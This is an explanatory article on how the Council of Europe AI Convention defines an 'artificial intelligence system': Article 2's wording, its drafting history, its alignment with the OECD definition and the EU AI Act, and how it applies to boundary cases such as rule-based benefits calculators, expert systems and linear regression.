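# The definition of "artificial intelligence system" in the Council of Europe AI Convention

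## What the Convention's definition says and what depends on it

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a treaty that obliges the states that ratify it to keep the development and use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The organisation's ministers adopted the Convention, number 225 in the Council of Europe's treaty series, on 17 May 2024. Article 2 defines "artificial intelligence system". Nearly every duty in the Convention applies to activities in the lifecycle of such systems, from design to retirement, so the treaty does not cover software that doesn't meet the definition.

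The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states, best known for the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950. Its members include all 27 EU states and 19 others, such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Ukraine, but it is not an EU body. It is easily confused with the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the EU's governments vote on EU law.

Work on an AI treaty began in 2019 with a temporary committee that studied whether one was feasible. The Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) took over in 2022 and met ten times between April that year and March 2024 to negotiate the text, according to the Council of Europe's page *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)*. The Council's 46 member states negotiated alongside the European Union and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, as the Council announced on the day of adoption.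 Sixty-eight representatives of civil society, academia and industry took part as observers.

A framework convention binds states to general principles and lets them choose how to carry those out. Article 1(2) requires each Party (a state, or the EU, once it has ratified and the treaty is in force for it) to "adopt or maintain" suitable legislative, administrative or other measures. The word "maintain" allows a Party to conclude that its existing discrimination or data protection law is enough. The Explanatory Report, a commentary that the Council of Europe (2024) published with the treaty, lists interpretative guidance, circulars and court decisions among the acceptable measures. According to the same commentary, the drafters intended only to make existing human rights effective where AI is involved, not to create new ones. The Convention does not place duties directly on companies, so it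 affects a developer or a bank only through what its government does to comply.

In its overview of the treaty, the Council of Europe calls it "technology-neutral", meaning that it regulates what AI does to people and not the technology itself. The treaty still needs to define the technology to establish what its duties apply to.

### The wording of Article 2

Article 2 of the treaty text opened for signature (Council of Europe, 2024) defines an AI system in two sentences. The main one describes a "machine-based system" that has "explicit or implicit objectives" and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Those outputs, which may be decisions, recommendations, predictions or content, must be able to influence "physical or virtual environments". The second sentence, that AI systems "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment", is more an observation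 than a condition. The drafters took nearly all of this from the definition that the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation for economic policy, had revised in November 2023.

The definition does not mention danger, a field of use or a particular technique, so it covers a chess program that learned by playing against itself as well as a system that ranks asylum claims. A reader of Article 2 alone could conclude that the Convention calls for governments to supervise chess programs.

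### From the definition to a duty

Meeting the definition does not by itself put anyone under a duty. Paragraph 25 of the Explanatory Report says that Article 2 should be read together with the provisions on potential harm and on graduated measures. So the system must first meet the definition in Article 2, and the activity must then fall within Article 3. Article 1(2) then governs how much a Party has to do.

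Article 3 confines the Convention to lifecycle activities with "the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law". Nobody has to have suffered harm for the Convention to apply. The grammar leaves some doubt about whether the activity or the system must have this potential. Paragraph 25 of the Explanatory Report attributes it to systems, whereas Article 3(3), on research, attributes it to testing. The difference would matter if developers trained a harmless system on data from unlawful surveillance.

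Article 3 also separates public from private actors. The Convention applies in full to activities carried out by public authorities or by companies acting on their behalf. The Explanatory Report extends this to contractors and to private providers of public services. For all other private activity, a Party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose and declare how it will do so. It can apply the Convention's principles and obligations (Chapters II to VI) to companies or take "other appropriate measures", which may include voluntary ones, according to the Explanatory Report.

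The Dutch government's Treaty Database reproduces three such declarations under the title *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Norway will apply the principles and obligations to private actors. Ukraine has chosen other measures. The EU will apply the principles and obligations through its AI Act. If Norway and Ukraine both ratify on these terms, the same credit-scoring model could be subject to the full set of principles at a Norwegian bank and to looser rules at a Ukrainian one, even if both countries agree that it is an AI system.

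The Convention excludes some activities regardless of the system involved. It does not cover national defence at all. A Party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, though those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The Explanatory Report keeps this second exclusion fairly narrow. Ordinary police work remains covered as long as national security is not at stake, and so does a dual-use system to the extent that it is intended for purposes unrelated to national security. Article 3 also exempts, with conditions, research on systems that are not yet available for use.

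For whatever remains, Article 1(2) requires measures that are "graduated and differentiated" according to how severe and how probable the harm is.

A spam filter and a program that scores benefit claims for likely fraud are both AI systems under Article 2 if they learned their tasks from past examples. The filter infers a label from an email, which changes what appears in a mailbox, and the scoring program infers a number from a claim, which changes whom an investigator visits. The definition provides no way to rank one above the other.

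Article 3 distinguishes the home email filter from the welfare agency's fraud score. The filter hardly affects anyone's rights, so the Convention probably doesn't cover it. The fraud score can cause a family to lose its income, and may do so more often for some groups than for others, so it raises concerns about both equality and privacy. Because a welfare agency is a public authority, the Convention applies in full, even if the agency pays a contractor to run the program.

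What a Party must do then depends on the severity and probability of adverse impacts. For the fraud scorer, a Party would need measures under Article 14 so that claimants can get enough information to contest a decision and can lodge a complaint. Article 15 requires procedural safeguards where a system significantly affects the enjoyment of human rights. Article 16 requires the Party to have risks assessed and monitored and, where appropriate, to require testing before first use. The Party must also consider whether certain uses call for a ban or a moratorium. If a Party did treat the home spam filter as within Article 3, its existing data protection law would very likely be enough.

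The result depends on the setting as much as on the software. If the welfare agency installs the same filter on its inbox and the filter silently discards appeals against benefit decisions, it obstructs people's access to a remedy, even though its code and its status under Article 2 have not changed.

A broad definition need not bring heavy duties. Articles 1 and 3 should largely reassure a government or company that fears red tape for trivial software. They are less reassuring for someone who fears that dangerous systems will escape regulation, because paragraph 17 of the Explanatory Report leaves it to each Party to weigh the competing interests. For example, Article 2 would not stop a government from rating its fraud-scoring system as low-risk.

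The definition matters most when a system fails it, because that system is then outside the Convention however much harm it does, whereas a system that meets it must still be assessed under Articles 3 and 1(2). If officials wrote every scoring rule by hand, the fraud program might well fall outside Article 2, even though the same families could lose the same income. General human rights law would still protect them, and Article 22 leaves a Party free to offer wider protection than the Convention requires. But the Convention itself would not help them, and Article 1(2) cannot bring an excluded system back within its scope. This is a reason to prefer a definition that errs on the broad side when later provisions can reduce the obligations that follow.

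### Who decides what the words mean

The Explanatory Report is the obvious place to look when Article 2 is unclear. It opens by stating that it may help readers understand the treaty but "does not constitute an instrument providing an authoritative interpretation" of it. If the two differ, the treaty text prevails, and its English and French versions have equal authority.

Paragraph 25 of the commentary adds little, since anyone who read Articles 1 and 3 would arrive at the same sequence of tests without it. Paragraph 24 adds a contrast between AI systems and simpler traditional software that runs on rules defined only by people. Article 2 does not state this contrast explicitly, so a court that wanted to exclude rule-based software would have to rely on the verb "infers", with the commentary as support.

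Once the Convention is in force, a Conference of the Parties can make recommendations on interpretation. If two Parties disagree, Article 29 directs them to negotiate or use any other peaceful means they choose. The Convention sets up no court of its own, so national regulators and judges will probably do most of the interpreting. Until the Conference exists, CDNET, the steering committee that succeeded the CAI, acts as custodian of the Convention and promotes ratification, as the civil-society project CADE reports in *Council of Europe establishes new steering committee on emerging digital technologies*.

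A Party has little room to narrow the definition on its own. Paragraph 24 of the commentary says a Party may specify the definition further in domestic law "without limiting its scope". The commentary is not treaty text, but Article 34 of the treaty also restricts Parties. It permits only one reservation, which concerns how federal states divide powers between central and regional government, so a Party cannot ratify the Convention and reserve the right to use a narrower version of Article 2. Changing the definition for everyone would require an amendment that every Party accepts.

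The definition applies only to this treaty. Article 2 begins "For the purposes of this Convention", and the drafters say in the Explanatory Report that they did not intend to give the term a universal meaning. A country can keep a different definition of AI in its copyright law or procurement rules, as long as the measures it uses to carry out the Convention cover every system that meets the Article 2 definition.

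Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), the EU will implement the Convention exclusively through the AI Act and other relevant EU law. The AI Act's definition of an AI system is very close to the one in Article 2 of the Convention, but not identical. Officials in EU countries will mostly work from the AI Act's definition, so any gap between the two wordings would be a gap in how the EU carries out the Convention.

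### Status in December 2026

The Convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 but is not yet in force. Article 30 requires five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states. Three months must pass after that requirement is met, and the Convention then enters into force on the first day of the following month. If the missing ratifications arrived by the end of December 2026, it would enter into force by 1 April 2027.

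So far, only the EU has ratified the Convention, on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (Council of Europe, 2026), published that September, reports 21 signatures and calls the EU the treaty's first Party. That description is slightly premature, since the Convention will bind the EU only when it enters into force. Neither the Council of Europe's news listing, which runs to 24 November 2026, nor the Treaty Database shows any other ratification.

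The signatories are the EU, fifteen member states of the Council of Europe and five non-member countries: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. A signatory that has not ratified is not yet bound.

The EU's ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe member states, because the EU is not a member state. Its 27 members cannot supply those three for now, because the Council of the European Union decided that only the Union should join. It reasoned that the Convention overlaps so heavily with EU law that the Union alone has the power to conclude it. Under the decision, if the Union fails to obtain 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, the European Commission should propose letting the member states join as well. But the Conference settles its voting rules only after the treaty enters into force, so this would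 almost certainly come too late to help. In practice, the three ratifications must come from the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU. Fifteen of those have signed, and one of the fifteen, Switzerland, was still discussing its path to ratification in September 2026.

The United Kingdom and Norway have signed the treaty but not ratified it, and France has not signed separately because the EU signed on behalf of its members. When the CAI met in November 2025, the EU delegation reported that its own ratification procedures were still under way and expressed support for the treaty's "early entry into force", according to the meeting report (Council of Europe, 2025). Some websites give a different account. For example, an August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) wrongly states that the treaty had passed its ratification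 threshold, with the United Kingdom, France and Norway among those that had ratified, and would enter into force on 1 November 2025.

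## How the wording was drafted and aligned, 2022 to 2024

Before the CAI settled on the OECD's wording in December 2023, its Chair proposed three other definitions of an AI system. The Chair wrote them as starting points, and the negotiating states never agreed to any of them, so a change between drafts does not show that governments had changed their minds. The drafts illustrate how hard it is to cover modern AI without also covering ordinary software.

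### Three definitions tested on two programs

Two programs make the differences easier to see. One is a benefits calculator that only applies rules officials wrote in full, such as what payment a single parent with two children gets if their income is below a certain level. The other is a text generator, a language model that learned from large amounts of writing and can draft a letter or an essay.

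The Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), dated 30 June, covered any "machine-based system" capable of "informing or autonomously generating outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions". The system also had to use data from machines or people and influence its environment. The benefits calculator fits this definition because it uses a claimant's details to produce a decision that changes how much money the claimant gets. It fits even if a program with fixed rules generates nothing "autonomously", because the draft also covered systems that merely inform an output.

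It is a little less certain that the zero draft covered the text generator, because the draft did not list "content" among the outputs. But the words "such as" left the list open, and a language model works by predicting the next piece of text, so a court would probably have included the text generator in the definition.

The CAI discussed this draft at its second meeting, from 21 to 23 September 2022, when its deadline for the whole treaty was still November 2023, according to *Second Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) by the International Chamber of Commerce, a worldwide business federation. The Chair then replaced the definition entirely.

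The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated 6 January, redefined an AI system as an "algorithmic system" that uses "computational methods derived from statistics or other mathematical techniques". The system had to carry out functions that people associate with human intelligence, or that would otherwise require it, and it had to assist or replace the judgement of human decision-makers. The draft's open list of functions included prediction, planning, translation, problem-solving and text generation.

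Under this wording, the text generator's function was on the list, but the system still had to assist or replace a decision-maker's judgement. A model that helps a judge draft a ruling would qualify, but one that floods a social network with fake comments before an election might not, since it is unclear whose judgement it assists or replaces. The benefits calculator qualifies more easily, because working out what a family is entitled to would otherwise take an official's intelligence, and arithmetic is a mathematical technique.

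The January draft also contained the phrase "as defined herein and in the domestic law of each Party". If a system had to meet both definitions, a government could have excluded almost any system from the treaty by writing a narrow national definition. The adopted Convention does not let governments limit its scope in this way.

The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), dated 7 July, kept the references to an algorithmic system and to statistical or mathematical methods. It dropped the comparison with human intelligence, the list of functions and the reference to domestic law. A system now qualified if it "generates text, sound, image or other content", or if it assists or replaces human decision-making.

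That clearly brought the text generator within the definition, but it also made the definition the broadest of the three. It would have covered nearly any program that helps someone make a decision, arguably even a spreadsheet that adds up a household budget. A new sentence let the Conference of the Parties interpret the definition in line with technological developments. An asterisk marked the whole article as a proposal from the Chair that the CAI had not yet discussed.

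The Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, dated 18 December 2023, contains the results of the CAI's second reading and changed the wording again. Article 2 followed the OECD definition almost word for word, except that outputs "may" rather than "can" influence an environment. The article no longer included the sentence on interpretation.

| Draft | Core of the definition | Benefits calculator | Text generator |
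|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2022 | Machine-based system that informs or generates outputs | Covered | Probably covered |
| 6 January 2023 | Algorithmic system with functions associated with human intelligence | Probably covered, unless national law excluded it | Covered if it assists or replaces a decision-maker's judgement |
| 7 July 2023 | Algorithmic system using statistical or mathematical methods | Probably covered | Covered |
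| 18 December 2023 | System that infers how to generate outputs | Probably not covered | Covered |

The switch to the OECD's wording confirmed that the treaty covers text generators, and it probably removed the benefits calculator from the treaty's scope.

### What commenters asked for

The CAI's secretariat gathered written comments on the zero draft in the Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), dated 8 September. Microsoft, one of the internet companies that work with the Council of Europe, wanted the definition to focus more clearly on systems developed through machine learning "and other artificial intelligence techniques", so that it would exclude "more conventional software systems". It recommended building on the OECD's basic concepts. It also warned that a proposed duty on public bodies would cover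 "mundane software functionalities" in email services and spreadsheets.

The benefits calculator suggests that Microsoft had read the zero draft correctly, but the company's proposed remedy was weaker. A definition of AI that refers to "other artificial intelligence techniques" is circular, and the 2019 OECD definition, then in force, did not exclude conventional software either. It covered machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives", which fairly describes a benefits calculator.

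ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, took the opposite view in the same compilation. It praised the zero draft's breadth, arguing that a definition based on the characteristics of systems "rather than concrete techniques" would be "more future-proof" than other regulatory initiatives. This is reasonable, since a list of techniques becomes outdated when researchers invent a new one.

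ALLAI also offered what it called a slightly more elaborate alternative, which covered computer systems that decide on actions "according to predefined parameters" by perceiving and analysing their environment, and that adapt their behaviour by analysing the effects of their earlier actions. ALLAI did not specify whether a system had to do both. If both were required, the alternative would have been much narrower than the text ALLAI was praising, because many systems stop learning once deployed.

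The Istanbul Bar Association doubted that a treaty should define the term at all and preferred to leave it to national law. The January draft's reference to domestic law was a partial step toward that approach, but nothing in the published drafts links it to the association's view.

Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation that sat in the CAI as an observer, had a different complaint about the January definition, which was that it diverged from both the OECD's definition and the one in the EU's proposed AI Act. The temporary committee that preceded the CAI had recommended that the treaty's definitions be compatible with those in other AI instruments as far as possible. In *First thoughts on the revised zero draft* (2023), published in April, the organisation concluded that this "doesn't appear to be the case at the moment" and asked for definitions that were precise and able to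 outlast new developments.

The business group ICC (2023) objected to the July draft on similar grounds. It argued that the definition "could be interpreted in an overly broad manner", because many algorithms that nobody would normally call AI help people make decisions. It asked the CAI to align the text with the OECD and other bodies, such as UNESCO and the International Organization for Standardization.

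ICC's replacement text would not have solved the problem ICC described, because it was the OECD's 2019 definition with minor changes and would still have covered the benefits calculator. It also lacked the July draft's explicit mention of generated content. ICC wanted the Conference of the Parties to be able to "revise" the definition as well as interpret it, which could have let the Conference change what ratifying states had agreed to without using the treaty's amendment procedure.

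By September 2023, Microsoft, the human rights organisation Global Partners Digital and the business federation ICC had all pointed the CAI towards the OECD. They did not necessarily agree on which software the treaty should cover. Microsoft and ICC wanted a narrower definition, while Global Partners Digital mainly wanted a consistent one.

### Two meanings of "technology-neutral"

Switzerland and Malta raised a more basic objection in the 2022 compilation. Under the heading "Technology Neutrality", Switzerland wrote that the treaty should, wherever possible, regulate the undesirable effects of AI rather than "the 'technology' AI per se". Malta complained that the AI laws then under discussion were too specific to one technology, because they restricted the use of AI in an activity rather than the activity itself. It agreed that social scoring, for example, needs regulation, but thought a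 law about a technology was the wrong place for it.

ALLAI meant something different when it praised a definition for avoiding concrete techniques. People call both ideas "technology-neutral", but they lead to different laws.

Suppose a city ranks its residents by their behaviour and uses the ranking to decide who gets public housing. A definition that names no technique treats the ranking the same whether it comes from a neural network or a simpler statistical model, but does not apply if clerks compile the ranking by hand. A law that consistently regulated effects would treat the clerks' ranking and the neural network's alike, and would not need to define AI.

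The Convention is technology-neutral in ALLAI's sense, since Article 2 names no technique, but only partly so in the Swiss and Maltese sense. In the Explanatory Report, the drafters state that they did not intend to regulate AI technologies "as such" (paragraph 12) and that a Party may rely on "horizontal" measures, such as non-discrimination law, that apply whatever the technology (paragraph 21) (Council of Europe). Article 1(2) of the December 2023 draft already contained a sentence allowing such measures, and the adopted treaty keeps it.

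A Party may therefore use one law to protect people from both the clerks and the neural network, but the Convention only obliges it to protect them where an AI system is involved. The Council of Europe is referring to effects when it describes the treaty as technology-neutral. That description is somewhat overstated, because the treaty treats equal harms differently depending on whether the software infers.

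### How the OECD changed its definition

While the Chair was redrafting, the OECD was revising its own definition of an AI system. That definition first appeared in the OECD's 2019 *Recommendation on AI*, a set of principles that does not legally bind governments. Experts discussed possible changes in sessions between November 2022 and October 2023, and the OECD adopted the new definition on 8 November 2023.

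The OECD set out its reasons for updating the definition in a short article, *Updates to the OECD's definition of an AI system explained*. Governments that want to regulate AI need a definition to build on, and if they all use the same one, their rules can work together across borders. The OECD also wanted its text to be consistent with work under way in the EU and Japan.

It made five main changes to the 2019 wording:

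- "Human-defined objectives" became "explicit or implicit objectives". A developer may program an objective directly, but it may also be implicit in a set of rules, or the system may learn it.
- The system now "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", where before it simply made them. The OECD wanted to stress the role of input, which people or machines may supply.
- "Content" joined predictions, recommendations and decisions in the list of outputs, to make clear that the definition covers generative AI.
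- "Real" environments became "physical" ones, which the OECD presented as a clarification.
- "Adaptiveness after deployment" joined autonomy as something that varies between systems, because some systems go on changing after their developers release them.

The OECD added "content" in response to the spread of text and image generators. This probably changed the definition less than it seems to, because the earlier list was open-ended and a generated text can count as a prediction. The verb "infers" matters far more for the Convention. The 2019 definition would have covered the benefits calculator, but the 2023 definition probably does not. If the CAI had finished on its original schedule and borrowed the OECD definition in force at the time, the treaty would have covered a good deal of rule-based software.

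### The AI Act and the EU's negotiating mandate

The EU was changing its own definition over the same period. In April 2021 the European Commission had proposed an AI Act that defined an AI system as software developed with one or more techniques listed in an annex: machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches such as expert systems, and statistical methods, including search and optimisation. This definition was close to the opposite of what ALLAI wanted. It was also broad, since much software that few people would call AI uses statistical methods.

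In December 2022 the Council of the European Union removed the annex's statistical category but still named machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches in the definition itself. The European Parliament's definition named no techniques. Its negotiators agreed in March 2023 on a definition that was "effectively that of" the OECD, as the trade publication Biometric Update reported in *EU AI Act definition of AI aligns with OECD definition*.

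The borrowing may have gone in both directions. The Parliament's June 2023 position contained the phrases "explicit or implicit objectives" and "physical or virtual environments" five months before the OECD adopted them. The dates alone don't show whether the Parliament took the phrases from the OECD's expert discussions or the OECD adjusted its text to suit the EU, in line with its stated aim.

When the OECD adopted its revised definition, observers already expected it to go into the AI Act, according to CR-online's *OECD updates definition of Artificial Intelligence*. The Parliament and the Council reached political agreement on the Act on 9 December 2023, with a definition modelled on the OECD's. The CAI's draft with the OECD wording followed nine days later.

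The EU had a strong interest in this outcome. The European Commission's *Annex to the Recommendation for a Council Decision* (August 2022) had recommended that EU negotiators seek a treaty "fully compatible" with the proposed AI Act, "taking into account future developments in the legislative process", with provisions flexible enough to allow for future technology. It did not call for any particular definition.

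Member states adjusted the language that October. The Council of the European Union's compromise text, *Draft Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022), replaced "fully compatible" with "consistent with the objectives and the provisions" of the proposed Act. The new wording is slightly looser, since two laws can share objectives without matching word for word.

The Council of the European Union authorised the talks on 21 November 2022. In the recitals of *Council Decision (EU) 2022/2349*, it noted that the Convention would overlap with the AI Act "to a large extent" and that international and EU law had to "remain consistent". An addendum contained the more detailed directives.

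Because the Commission had tied the treaty to the unfinished AI Act, the EU's goal changed whenever the Act did. Consistency with the Act could have meant a list of techniques in 2022, but by the end of 2023 it meant the OECD's wording. The mandate did not determine the text on its own, since the Chair proposed a quite different definition in January 2023, about six weeks after the Council's decision.

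### Why the CAI took the OECD's text

The drafters explain in paragraph 23 of the Explanatory Report why they drew on the OECD's definition. They cite "the high quality of the work carried out by the OECD and its experts" and the need for more international cooperation on AI. They also wanted to help harmonise AI governance worldwide, including its terminology, so that a country can apply several AI instruments coherently within its own legal system.

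These are good reasons for a treaty meant to attract states from several continents. Seven of the eleven non-member states in the negotiations, including the United States, Canada and Japan, belong to the OECD, as do most EU countries. Their governments had just approved the same sentence there, which must have made it easier to accept than a new one from the Chair.

The drafters' reasons for choosing the definition are mostly about who else uses it. None of them explains why a human rights treaty should cover a fraud score produced by machine learning but not one calculated from rules that officials wrote. The drafters mention the contrast with traditional software in their next paragraph, but only to describe the definition, not to justify choosing it.

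The public record does not show who argued for the switch to the OECD text. The second reading took place between the July and December drafts. Neither the December draft nor the Explanatory Report names a delegation that proposed the change. ICC complained in September 2023 that the published July draft left out "significant aspects of discussions", so outsiders had trouble following the talks even at the time.

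The EU is an obvious possible source of the wording. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) reports that the EU pursued "consistency with the AI Act" in the negotiations and calls the two definitions "fully aligned", because both rest on the OECD's. The EU wanted the definitions to match, but this doesn't prove that it proposed the text. The OECD also took part in the CAI's work, and the non-European members had their own reasons to prefer the OECD's wording.

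Whoever proposed the definition, it seems to have met little resistance by December. That month's draft gives three versions of the rules on private companies and puts many other passages in square brackets to mark disagreement. Article 2, which contains the definition, has no brackets or alternatives, although governments could still scrutinize all provisions further.

The CAI settled on this wording before the OECD had published its full explanation of it. The OECD (2024) released its *Explanatory memorandum on the updated OECD definition of an AI system* on 5 March 2024, eleven weeks after the December draft and six days before the CAI opened its final session. The drafters "took note" of the memorandum in the Explanatory Report, but they had little time to reconsider the definition in response.

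## What each term includes and excludes, compared with the EU AI Act

Most terms in Article 2 describe AI systems without excluding much. The exception is "infers", which separates AI from ordinary software and is the hardest to apply. The Convention, the OECD definition and Article 3(1) of the AI Act all use it in the same phrase, and the three texts differ only in a few details.

| Element | Convention | OECD definition | AI Act | What it excludes |
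|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | "machine-based system" | Same | Same | Work that people do by hand |
| Objectives | "explicit or implicit objectives" | Same | Same | Nothing |
| Inference | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Same | Same | Software that only runs rules people wrote in full |
| Outputs | Open list: predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | Same | Same | Almost nothing |
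| Environment | Outputs "may influence" it | Outputs "can influence" it | Outputs "can influence" it | Almost nothing |
| Autonomy | Second sentence: systems "vary" in it | Same as the Convention | "designed to operate with varying levels" of it | Fully manual tools, which fail "infers" anyway |
| Adaptiveness | Second sentence: systems "vary" in it | Same as the Convention | A system "may exhibit" it | Nothing |

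The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) is the most detailed official guide to these terms, though it interprets the AI Act's definition and not the Convention's. The Commission approved a draft on 6 February 2025 and formally issued the guidelines on 29 July. They are not binding, even within the EU, but the two definitions have nearly the same wording, and EU officials will probably consult the guidelines when they implement the Convention through the Act.

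### Terms that exclude little

"Machine-based" means that the system runs on a computer. The Commission counts quantum computers and even biological systems as machine-based, as long as they provide computing capacity. The term therefore excludes little more than work done by hand, such as a housing list that clerks compile on paper.

An objective may be explicit, such as minimising an error score, or implicit in the system's rules, training data or behaviour. In the OECD's example, a self-driving car programmed to obey traffic rules has the implicit objective of protecting lives. Almost any program has an objective in this sense, so the term excludes almost nothing. Including implicit objectives prevents a developer from arguing that a language model falls outside the definition because nobody wrote down its goals.

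Article 2's list of outputs is open-ended, and the definition applies regardless of which kind of output a system produces. According to the European Commission, a recommendation becomes a decision once it takes effect automatically. A welfare agency that has a caseworker confirm every fraud score may turn its program's decisions into recommendations, but the program is still an AI system.

The outputs must also be able to influence a physical or virtual environment. A robot arm meets this requirement by moving objects, and a spam filter does so by rearranging a mailbox. The requirement probably excludes few useful programs, if any.

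The Convention's English text says that outputs "may" influence an environment, whereas the OECD and the AI Act use "can". This difference probably has no legal effect, because treaty law presumes that a term means the same in every authentic language. The French text, which has equal authority, does not support reading "may" more broadly to cover effects that are merely possible. The certified bilingual treaty from the Council of Europe (2024) and the OECD's *Recommandation révisée du Conseil sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2024) both use "peuvent influer", and their French definitions are identical apart from an abbreviation. The Council of Europe corrected its French text in April 2025, but Article 2 already had this wording in the earlier version, the Council of Europe's *Convention-cadre du Conseil de l'Europe sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2024).

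### Autonomy and adaptiveness

The AI Act includes autonomy in its defining sentence, and the European Commission treats it as a necessary condition. The Convention and OECD definitions mention autonomy only in a second sentence, as something that varies in level between systems. That level could in principle be zero, so a system with no autonomy might seem to be AI under the Convention but not under the AI Act.

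In practice, such a system is hard to construct, because the Commission's threshold for autonomy excludes only systems that work entirely under manual control. A system that needs a person to supply every input still has enough autonomy if that person does not control or exactly specify the output. For example, a doctor who dictates a letter to a speech recogniser starts the program, supplies the sound and corrects the transcript, but the program selects the words.

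Any system that infers how to generate outputs will meet the autonomy threshold, because nobody has specified its outputs exactly. A crane that moves only when its operator pulls a lever has no autonomy, but it also doesn't infer anything, so it meets neither the Convention's definition nor the Act's.

The difference in wording would matter if a court set a higher threshold for autonomy. For example, if the Court of Justice of the European Union decided that a program which only advises a judge is not autonomous, the AI Act would no longer cover that program, but the Convention still would.

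The AI Act's phrase "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" closely follows the OECD's 2019 definition. The OECD replaced that wording in 2023 because readers might think it meant that a single system's autonomy changes over time, rather than that some systems are more autonomous than others.

Adaptiveness after deployment means that a system keeps learning while people use it, as when a speech recogniser adjusts to its owner's voice. None of the three texts requires this. The AI Act's "may exhibit" makes it optional, and the Convention's second sentence has the same effect.

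### "Infers how to generate outputs"

Engineers usually use "inference" for the step in which a finished model turns an input into an output. An image recogniser, for example, computes a label from the pixels of a photograph through a long series of additions, multiplications and other operations. If "infers" meant only this, it would not distinguish AI from ordinary software very well, since a benefits calculator also does arithmetic on its input.

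The OECD memorandum explains that, with the words "how to", the phrase "infer how to generate outputs" also refers to the building of a system, when developers derive a model from data. The European Commission interprets the AI Act in the same way. It relies on recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, which refers to the capability "to derive models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data".

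On this reading, a model remains an AI system after it stops learning. Once training ends, a neural network applies fixed numbers to each new input, and may do so unchanged for years. The training process worked out its rules from examples and nobody wrote them, although in use the network could look like a program with fixed rules.

The same reasoning applies to simpler tools. Suppose a bank uses past loans to calculate how many points each fact about an applicant should be worth, then builds a spreadsheet that adds up the points. Under the "how to" reading, the spreadsheet is probably part of an AI system because the points came from data, even though the spreadsheet only does addition. Otherwise, a bank could avoid the definition by copying a learned model into ordinary software.

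Even with this explanation, "infers" could still be criticised as too vague. The European Commission quotes an international technical standard, ISO/IEC 22989, that defines inference as "reasoning by which conclusions are derived from known premises". The premises may be facts or rules. A benefits calculator arguably infers in this sense, because it reaches a conclusion from a fact (the claimant's income) and a rule (the income limit). The OECD explains that a system infers when it computes an output by processing its input through "one or more models and underlying algorithms", and a payment formula could count as a model.

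The Explanatory Report's contrast with traditional software arguably supplies the missing limit, but only as commentary. According to the Council of Europe, the drafters defend the wording as both precise and "sufficiently abstract and flexible" to accommodate new technology. Those aims conflict, and the drafters mostly achieved flexibility.

A better reply to the related objection, that "infers" covers too much, is that duties scale with risk. The European Commission expects the "vast majority" of AI systems to face no requirements under the AI Act. This doesn't fully answer the complaint about vagueness, since an agency whose software affects people's incomes still has to know whether the definition covers that software.

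### Four systems at the boundary

A modern **speech recogniser** meets all three definitions. It learns from recordings, for example by predicting the next piece of an audio signal, and produces text. The Commission lists such systems among its examples of machine learning.

The fixed-rule benefits calculator is probably outside all three, since recital 12 excludes rule-based software in almost the same words as paragraph 24 of the Explanatory Report. The Commission calls such software "basic data processing" and gives the example of a database query that finds all customers who bought a certain product last month.

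**Hand-written expert system.** An expert system seems to meet the definition even though it also runs on rules that people wrote, because a separate program, called an inference engine, selects which rules to combine in each case. A medical expert system might contain several hundred rules linking symptoms to diseases. Its engine can combine them to reach a diagnosis for a set of symptoms that no doctor considered when writing the rules.

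The AI Act covers expert systems fairly clearly. Recital 12 includes "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", and the Commission names early medical expert systems as an example. The Convention has no equivalent to that wording, and a strict reading of paragraph 24 would exclude expert systems because people wrote all their rules. But the OECD memorandum, which the Convention's drafters took note of, includes symbolic systems, which reason with explicit facts and rules. The French text also supports including expert systems slightly, because it uses the verb "déduit" and expert systems deduce conclusions from rules. The Convention therefore probably covers them, though less clearly than the AI Act.

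Awkwardly, this means that two benefits programs could apply the same rules and pay every family the same amount, yet be classified differently. The one that uses an inference engine might be an AI system, while the one written as a fixed sequence of steps might not.

The Commission's guidelines are also inconsistent about what counts as an AI system. They list search methods among AI techniques, but exclude a chess program that uses minimax, a classic method of searching through possible moves that assumes the opponent will always choose the best reply. They also refer in passing to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how these differ from the medical expert systems that the guidelines include.

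**Linear regression.** A linear regression predicts a number by weighting known facts and adding them up. To estimate how much an agency has overpaid on a claim, an analyst might use this formula:

overpayment = *a* + *b* × months since last review + *c* × number of address changes

The analyst chooses which facts to include, and the computer finds the values of *a*, *b* and *c* that give the smallest total of squared errors on past claims. Nobody wrote those values, so the system inferred how to generate its output, and the Convention's wording covers it. If the agency used the same formula only to study what had caused past overpayments, the case for calling it an AI system would be weaker, because the Commission excludes software intended solely for descriptive analysis or for testing hypotheses.

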